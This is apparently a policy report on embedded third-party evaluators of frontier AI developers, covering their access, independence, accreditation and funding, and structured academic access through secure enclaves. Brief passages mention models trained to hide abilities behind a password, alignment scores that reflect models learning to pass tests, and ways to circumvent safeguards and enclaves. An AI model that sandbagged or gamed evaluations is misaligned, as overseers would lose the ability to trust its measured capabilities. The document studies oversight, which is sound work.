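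The paper leaves dangerous capability evaluations out of the recommended minimum because it concentrates on how developers use AI internally. It also points out that running tests on a final version usually requires only an interface. But checking a developer's own tests requires records and conversations, which an embedded reviewer is much better placed to get.

Documents, staff and systems are most useful together, because evaluators can compare them. Someone reviewing the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview could read the full internal report, ask the specialists how they reached one conclusion from conflicting scores, and rerun the automated tasks. If the specialists remembered serious objections that the report left out, the reviewer could investigate those next. Staff can also explain unwritten practices.

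Each source has drawbacks. Employees may guard their words or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see. Documents can become evidence in lawsuits once outsiders have copies. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt other people's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer should grant any request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. This would help the evaluator judge whether a withheld document is dangerous or merely embarrassing, although the evaluator would still have to take the developer's word for what it contains.

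**Duration.** A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators must choose it before they understand the material. In the OpenAI investigation, a team that left after two days would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts. Evaluators could instead stay until they have answered an agreed list of questions, up to a maximum length. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the most important period is probably from the design of the test to the release decision. A reviewer who was there from the start could object to a sample of six people before the trial began.

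The evaluators' agreement with the developer determines how candid they can be. It should cover what they can see, how they handle it, which financial and other ties would compromise them, and what happens if a court demands their records. Developers have some reason to worry about such demands, because a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

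Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish, but these would undermine the paper's other options. If companies withdrew after bad findings, the published assessments would come mostly from companies that did well, and readers would get too favourable a picture of the industry. An agreement with such a clause should at least require the developer to announce that it has withdrawn.

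**Escalation.** Evaluators who find a serious problem need to be able to report it to someone who can act on it. Under the paper's proposal, a named senior employee reviews the findings, and the developer publishes a plan saying which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved problems go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Until the government becomes part of the process, all of these recipients are part of the developer's own governance.

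### Safer for the model, riskier for trade secrets

Remote access usually means sending credentials over the internet, and anyone who steals them may gain the same access as the evaluator. The March theft reported by METR (2026) gave attackers access only to public models, but deeper access is more dangerous. Stolen credentials for a system that exposes a model's internals could help an attacker take the weights or disable safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators still need to go beyond black-box tests, and describe technical safeguards for doing so remotely.

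When evaluators work on site, the developer can also use physical safeguards. Evaluators work on company computers in a locked room, and staff can accompany them and screen their notes before they leave. A hazardous protocol does not have to reach the evaluators' own network. Evaluators could still remember an idea, but few people could memorise a long technical document or a model's weights.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work in the developer's office. Evaluators may overhear conversations, see unrelated projects on a screen, or learn how the company's engineers approach a problem, none of which can be redacted. Employees also say things in person that they would not put in a document. Developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated teams and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules,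 evaluators could pose less of a risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

The break-even rule shows why the public and the developer might disagree about this exchange. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer who saw all the material brought an expected benefit of 0.75 units, and a 1% chance of a leak brought an expected harm of 1 unit. Suppose that working on site halves that chance, which lowers the expected harm to 0.5, but adds a 2% chance of leaking a trade secret worth 30 units to the developer, an expected loss of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. The public would admit the reviewer, because 0.75 is more than 0.5. The developer would refuse if it counted both the harm and its own loss, because together they come to 1.1.

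### Inspectors at power plants and banks

Government inspectors have worked inside companies in other industries for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff to announce their arrival. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest American banks. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation.

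Many of the practical safeguards proposed for AI come from industries such as banking and nuclear power. Charnock and colleagues report that banks must give European Central Bank inspection teams lockable offices and read-only access to relevant systems. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

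The comparison with nuclear inspectors and bank examiners is weaker on authority. They work for the state, the company cannot send them away, and their agencies can impose penalties or order a business to stop an activity. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The closest counterpart to a bank examiner is the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers but no staff inside the developers.

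International nuclear inspectors are a closer match. A state must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes, partly to protect industrial secrets, and inspectors visit only agreed points within a facility. Inspection can evidently be worthwhile even when the host has some say over who inspects and where. But those states have treaty obligations, whereas a developer that hosts METR does so voluntarily.

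### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

A review can only prevent harm if someone responds to it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the center tried to measure how often developers do. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then narrowed these to 211 unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that could amount to a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

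Of those, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public statement in which the company credited the finding and described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

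Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings with no documented response, since that category includes problems a developer fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Companies may have good reason to keep quiet about some security fixes. Casper has also campaigned for deeper access, so a sceptical reader might want someone else to repeat the classification. Still, the public usually can't find out whether a reported danger has gone away.

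Unlike outsiders, embedded evaluators can test whether a developer's fix works. They could then report, without publishing the details, that the developer had dealt with the problem. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, transport and finance.

### Access is not yet evidence

Soon after the companies' promises in September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to ensure that access would produce useful results. An evaluator working inside a company can still ask the wrong questions or rely on incomplete data. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

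Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, is more pessimistic about the state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies rarely make precise, falsifiable claims about loss of control, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to take control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on experts' private judgement.

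Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from developers' safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This would pressure companies to write clearer claims, which would answer part of Cotra's objection. But it cannot supply the missing methods, and a developer could respond by claiming less.

This problem affects dangerous capability evaluations less than it affects alignment assessments. Anthropic's virology trial had a numerical threshold, and an embedded reviewer could check whether the participants, the grading and the arithmetic supported the reported average. But access would not reveal how well a written protocol predicts success in a laboratory, because Anthropic doesn't know that either, and finding out requires a laboratory study.

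### Few evaluators, close to their hosts

Embedded evaluators can work fast and see a lot. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack less than seven weeks after it happened, and OpenAI was still working out the facts for much of that time. An embedded team that had already signed contracts and knew the company's systems could begin sooner. Evaluators who work with several developers can also build skills that no single company would need to maintain, as Apollo Research argues about scheming.

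Few such evaluators exist, however. METR took part in three of the four engagements, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent". People sent to study agents at Anthropic are not available to test models elsewhere. Evaluators also tend to have similar training and worries, so a second team from the same circle may miss the same problems as the first. The idea of extended peer review supports adding a statistician or someone who teaches laboratory work. Anthropic has begun to look more widely and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

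The most hostile assessment comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

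METR's record is better than this suggests. It had already said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But in a worrying footnote to its account of the OpenAI investigation, METR says that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The pressure came from the need to be invited back, so it would remain even if METR's staff had no friends at OpenAI.

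An evaluator who finds a serious danger cannot stop a release. Evaluators, like other reviewers, should not have a veto, but they could have the right to take an unresolved objection directly to a body that can act, such as the EU's AI Office. Contracts would have to permit this, and a developer that agreed to it voluntarily could still refuse to renew the contract.

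## Who accredits, chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for future access has a reason to go easy on that developer, as METR admitted after its work at OpenAI. Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company that hires them wants a clean report. Governments deal with it partly by licensing auditors. The equivalent for evaluators would be accreditation, in which a separate body formally recognises that an evaluator is competent, independent and secure. No organisation does this yet for dangerous capability evaluations, so developers decide who is qualified, choose their own reviewers and sometimes pay them.

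### What accreditation would involve

Competence is the hardest of these qualities to test. Chemical laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares their results. An accreditor could do something similar by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing whether an evaluator finds it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, then studied how well further training could bring out the ability without it.

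A test like this would measure false negatives directly, but it would need many models. An evaluator who found all ten hidden abilities in a test could still be missing about 26% of them in general, because someone who finds 74% has a 0.74^10 ≈ 5% chance of a perfect score. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. Hidden abilities may also be easier to find than natural ones. Reviewers who only read records would need a different exam, such as a trial report with planted errors.

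An accreditor would judge an evaluator's independence by looking at who owns it, where its money comes from, what else it sells to developers, and where its staff used to work. The accreditor could test the evaluator's security by hiring people to try to break in. Such a test might have found the sensitive outputs that METR had accidentally put in the wrong database.

The accreditor also has to be able to withdraw accreditation, which is difficult when there are few evaluators. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing listed American companies after a criminal conviction connected with its client Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm had collapsed and only four large accounting firms were left. Withdrawing METR's accreditation would remove much of the world's capacity for embedded assessments, so an accreditor would need milder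 penalties, such as suspending an evaluator from one kind of work.

Liability gives evaluators another reason to be careful. In 2015 the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had inflated its ratings before the financial crisis. A much smaller claim would bankrupt a non-profit evaluator, and the fear of one could drive good evaluators out of the field. Liability for negligence, with compulsory insurance, seems more workable than liability for every wrong conclusion. An evaluator should be liable for skipping half the agreed tests, but not for honestly misjudging an ambiguous result.

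Some of these parts exist already. Accredited firms certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate shows only that a company has orderly procedures, not that its virology trial could detect anything. The EU's AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators, and a group of evaluators has written its own independence rules, AEF-1. Even together, these don't create a body that can examine an evaluator, admit it and later expel it.

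### What current rules ask for

Three recent texts call for outside evaluators or auditors of frontier AI.

| Text | Force | What the outsider does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Companies choose whether to sign, but signing is a way to show compliance with binding law | Evaluates the model | How to measure qualifications and independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Audits the developer's compliance every year | Whether the developer's tests were any good |
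| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Assesses whether the developer's controls work | Who qualifies, who chooses them and what they may see |

**The EU code** comes closest to requiring an outside capability evaluation. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. These evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security. A developer can skip the requirement if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it also rewards a developer for setting terms that good evaluators will refuse.

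The AI Office has begun to define what makes an evaluator "qualified" and "independent". In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published its response to their comments. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the aim is a system for scoring evaluators on both qualities, including their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were mostly positive but raised some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may change. A score would help the office decide whether a developer had chosen a suitable evaluator, but the developer could still choose the most agreeable of the suitable ones.

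**Illinois SB 315** requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Charnock and colleagues quote both provisions and list SB 315 among regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own policy, not whether its capability evaluations were sound. An auditor checking Anthropic's virology trial for compliance would confirm that the trial took place, that the results reached the Responsible Scaling Officer and that the promised safeguards were in place. The trial could pass on all three counts even if its control group had only six people. To challenge that sample size, the auditor would need a different brief and probably a statistician.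 Compliance audits are still worthwhile, because a good test is no use if the company ignores the result.

**The White House accord** is a two-page agreement signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and by OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports. The committee is useful because it gives the external evaluator someone to report to above the managers who hired them. But the accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should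 police themselves.

In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors under the accord. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain if the answer were accreditation. The question is still fair, because a signatory could satisfy the accord's wording by hiring almost any outside firm.

Vague scope has already weakened one AI audit law. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change how employers behave. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit did not prove that anyone had broken it.

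In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as checking both a developer's own safety claims and its practices against outside standards, with secure access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. They suggest AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If a law named a level, readers would know how much confidence the audit could support, whereas "independent audit" could describe either end of the scale. Naming a level would not, however, stop a developer from choosing its own auditor.

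### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
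- Developers should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and should be able to talk to the company's board directly.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that will survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

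The second condition is a modest form of extended peer review, though the letter calls for "deep relevant technical expertise" and does not mention affected non-experts. The fourth is harder to reconcile with liability. Evaluators want protection from lawsuits by developers, while the public has an interest in being able to sue negligent evaluators. A law could serve both interests by limiting developers' claims but not those of injured third parties.

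The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the Forum, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could apparently pass while negotiating a job with the company under review. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

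Bak-Coleman's first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also scorns the idea that AI could destroy humanity, which most of these organisations take seriously. That disagreement probably explains some of his hostility, but his list of gaps doesn't depend on it. Most of the gaps would be easy to close with a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at developers, and with disclosure of job talks and donors' shareholdings, but better drafting can't change the fact that the developer decides whom to invite next time.

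### Anthropic and Accenture

On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced an arrangement that seems to fail the first condition. The consultancy Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

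Accenture is also a major customer and sales partner of Anthropic. When the two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic said they would form a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture has since become the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they would be warning Accenture's clients about a product that Accenture had helped to sell them.

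In October Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture's size partly protects it from such dependence. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so the firm could afford to lose the contract. But the managers who run its evaluation practice could depend on Anthropic for most of their budget, and those in the joint business group depend on Claude's reputation.

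Financial auditing shows the risk of letting evaluators do other business with the companies they evaluate. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would require Accenture to choose between evaluating Claude and selling services built on it.

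Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither exists. That is a reasonable excuse for paying an evaluator, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose one with so much other business at stake, although few firms could supply as many people.

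### Donors in place of clients

METR relies on philanthropy. In 2024, the Audacious Project, a donor collaboration, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* page reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR's *Why donate?* states that the organisation does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that METR had not taken payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It does use free credits from them, as it did in the OpenAI investigation.

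METR's funding arrangement is better than depending on fees from the company under review. A developer that dislikes METR's findings can deny it access in future, but can't cut its budget. METR also avoids Accenture's problem of having a product to sell.

Philanthropic money is less directly connected to developers. Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. METR's rule about employees would not obviously exclude a foundation whose wealth rises with AI share prices. A scandal that sharply lowered a developer's share price would shrink the money available to such a foundation's grantees, even if the foundation never mentioned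 the developer to them.

Donors also have their own priorities. They may, for example, care most about a model escaping human control and pay for work on that, leaving virology trials short of reviewers. Nobody outside the foundation can vote its directors out.

### Four ways to change who pays and who chooses

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays affects judgement. Until 1970, Moody's and Standard & Poor's charged investors for bond ratings. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's switched, the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest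 was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

With a pooled levy, no company would directly fund its own review. American audit regulation uses a levy only to pay for a supervisor. Listed companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects audit firms, but each company still hires its own auditor. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Still, registration and a well-funded inspector evidently do not guarantee good work.

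A levy on frontier developers would also have very few payers. If six companies shared the cost equally, the budget would fall by a sixth if any one of them left. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an opt-in fee from the industry and assign the auditors to companies. The plan's weakness is that the fee is voluntary, so the developer most in need of review has the most reason to stay out. A compulsory levy would fix this but would require legislation.

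The remaining problem is that developers choose their reviewers, which a regulator can address by assigning them instead. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a separate team remeasure some of the emissions. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

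Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants they visited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from how auditors were assigned. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot. The equivalent in a virology trial would be a second team regrading a sample of protocols or rerunning the automated tasks.

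Assignment has been politically difficult in finance. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law required a study instead, and the board was never created. In AI, assignment would also be difficult in practice, because there are only a handful of qualified evaluators and a regulator may have just one that can handle a given task. A developer should be able to object to an assigned evaluator for a stated reason, such as poor security or work for a rival, but the regulator should make the final decision.

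Rotation limits how friendly evaluators and developers become. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years, apparently because new auditors needed time to learn the business. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in three years, so an evaluator brought in by mandatory rotation could not rebuild its predecessor's knowledge in time. Rotating individuals rather than firms makes more sense. American rules require the partner who leads a company's audit to step down after five years but let the firm stay. An AI evaluator could replace its team leader more often and keep some colleagues in place for continuity.

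Public funding frees reviewers from commercial pressure, but some public reviewers are stricter than others. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors' concern for the local economy seemed to explain the gap better than differences in funding did. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions might have a similar concern. Public funding also carries the danger that politicians will direct the reviewers, as CAISI's small budget and loss of directors show.

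A compulsory levy combined with assignment looks like the most promising of these arrangements, because it resembles what worked in Gujarat and doesn't require the reviewers to be civil servants. Part of the money should pay for repeat checks of the evaluators' own work. Until a legislature passes such a law, developers could approximate this arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an outside board choose the evaluators. Donors could also contribute to the fund, which would make each donor less important.

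### Whether it is too early to accredit anyone

Accreditation needs a standard, and a standard set too early can preserve bad methods. Cotra's doubts about auditing also apply here, since she thinks nobody can confidently limit the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. An accreditor in 2024 might have required question sets that are too easy for today's models, and evaluators would have kept using them to stay accredited.

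Accreditation can also protect the firms that already have it. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to treat certain credit rating agencies as "nationally recognized", without defining the term. Mergers and a lack of new approvals had reduced the number to three by the early 2000s, and Congress had to create a formal registration process in 2006. In AI, long and detailed accreditation rules would favor Accenture, which has compliance departments, over a group of five virologists.

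The objection is strong against accrediting methods but weaker against accrediting the other qualities. An accreditor can test security and financial independence without a theory of how models scheme, and other industries already have ways to test both. Statistics is also mature, so an accreditor could reasonably certify people now to check sample sizes and control groups. For elicitation, it could test whether evaluators find hidden abilities and let them choose their own methods. That would favour a newcomer with a better technique over an established evaluator with a worse one, if the accreditor kept changing the test so nobody could train for it.

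An accreditor could also give provisional status for two years at a time, charge small organisations less, and accredit a team for one task rather than for evaluation in general. A laboratory teacher who joins an accredited team to check how beginners make mistakes shouldn't need a certificate of their own. Requiring one would exclude many of the people extended peer review is meant to bring in.

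Newcomers already can't compete freely, because a developer can turn them away without saying why. An accreditor that published its criteria and allowed appeals would at least have to give them a reason.

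## Controlled access for academic researchers

Most academic researchers want to study the evidence and publish what they find. They don't want to run a developer's release tests, so they have little need for accreditation as evaluators. Structured access lets vetted researchers study the model and the data under technical and legal controls, without taking either away. Statistical agencies have run such schemes for decades, but frontier developers mostly offer academics free or cheap use of their commercial models instead.

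### What academics add

Academics can ask questions that fall outside a contracted evaluator's contract, which helps when everyone working on an evaluation shares the same assumption. In 2023, for example, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford challenged the view that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow, arguing that many of the apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit answer rises from 80% to 98%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 11% (0.8^10) to 82%.

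The same reasoning applies to the 18 critical gates in Anthropic's virology trial. Participants with Claude Mythos Preview failed an average of 4.3, so they passed about 76%. If the gates were independent and equally hard, about 0.7% of protocols would pass all 18. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures, 15% would. Steady progress on individual gates could therefore sharply increase the share of workable protocols. Alternatively, nearly everyone may fail the same few hard gates, in which case average failures could fall a lot without any protocol becoming workable. A researcher with the gate-by-gate scores could test which explanation fits better.

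Academics can also repeat a developer's tests, which makes it harder for the developer to publish only its best runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication requires access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it.

A tenured professor can build a reputation by showing that a well-known result is wrong, and doesn't need the developer to invite them back. But journals prefer surprising findings to careful confirmations, and some academics take grants from developers or hope to work for them.

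### How a structured access scheme works

The researcher first applies, stating the research question, the material needed to answer it, and why less sensitive material would not be enough. For example, someone testing the theories about critical gates would need each participant's score on each gate, but not the protocols.

The host then vets the person and the project separately, because a trustworthy person can propose a dangerous study. The US Census Bureau runs background checks on researchers who want to use its confidential records and has them swear a lifelong oath of secrecy. Breaking it can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. A scheme for AI evaluations would also need a biosecurity specialist to judge whether the findings could help an attacker.

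Approved researchers work in a secure research environment, a computer system that the host controls and that prevents them from copying files out. They may access it from a supervised room or through a locked-down remote connection. The equivalent for a model is a research interface that lets them study its answers, and perhaps its internal states, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

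The host logs which files researchers open and which commands they run. Logs deter misuse and help investigators after a leak, but they also show the host what a researcher suspects. If the host is the developer, it can prepare its reply before the criticism appears. An independent host would avoid this.

Before any result leaves the environment, a trained checker looks for hidden disclosures. Two averages that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. If twelve people average 4.25 errors and the same group without one member averages 4.00, the missing person made 12 × 4.25 − 11 × 4.00 = 7 errors. A similar subtraction on health records could expose a patient's diagnosis. One person's error count in an evaluation is usually harmless, and the checker should worry more about a table showing which laboratory step the model helped with most.

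Finally, the researcher publishes. Other academics can check the work only if they have access to the same environment, so the host should keep the data and analysis code there.

### Running an analysis without seeing the data

Some schemes let researchers analyze raw data without seeing it. A team at Oxford University built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to do this with English health records. Researchers write their code on artificial records with the same structure, and the platform runs it on the real records and returns only checked results. The first study linked the records of 17 million adults to about 11,000 deaths from COVID-19. The same approach would work for evaluation data, though researchers who never read a transcript may miss oddities they hadn't thought to search for.

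A second problem with testing a proprietary model is that both sides have secrets to protect. An evaluator who sends private questions to a developer's servers risks exposing them, and a developer who hands over its model risks losing the weights. The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that helps organisations analyse data they cannot show each other. In 2024 it tried PySyft with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using only public material. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the three organisations ran an open-source stand-in for Anthropic's models on a biology dataset inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep the computer's operator from reading its contents.

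A trial with real confidential material followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and the institute used its own. In this kind of arrangement, each side encrypts its material and approves the code that will run. The chip produces a signed record of the software in the enclave, and each side releases its decryption key only if the record matches what it approved. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the answers.

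The trial showed that two organisations can protect their real secrets from each other during a test. The announcements focus on that protection and give no scores for the model, so they don't show whether the tests found anything that ordinary access would have missed. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the method as particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

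The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. In October 2025, academics showed that an attack called TEE.fail could defeat such enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment if the attacker could physically reach the server. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google not to tamper with its own machines. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time. They say these tools need to become more efficient and less laborious before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

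Hiding prompts from the developer also conflicts with logging. This matters little with an ordinary model, but a malicious researcher could ask a helpful-only model for a weapon design without the developer noticing. Both sides could prevent this by approving code that grades the answers inside the enclave and releases only the scores, but then neither side could read the answers to check for grading mistakes.

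### What developers offer now

In 2023 and 2024, academics mainly asked for credits to use commercial models and for deeper access through research interfaces. They have since received plenty of credits. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten schemes open to academics on 19 September 2026, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten give credits, two give seats (accounts on a paid plan), one gives computing time and one gives a mixture. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups.

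Credits and seats let researchers run experiments on a released model with its safeguards on, which is enough to rerun a public benchmark or look for ways round a filter. This access is below AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels, and includes none of the developer's evaluation records. Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives eligible life-science organisations specialised access, but it is meant to help them do biology rather than check Anthropic's tests.

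Lavinda found that the schemes explain eligibility much better than what happens after researchers apply. Five of the ten accept only certain types of institution. Six don't state how long access lasts, and seven report nothing about whether researchers used their access or what they produced. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the schemes' terms produced the same counts.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, followed one award, a 25-seat workspace at an American university. The university's policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after a review was requested, the only response was an automatic ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it shows that a developer can count an award as access while the researchers are still waiting to begin.

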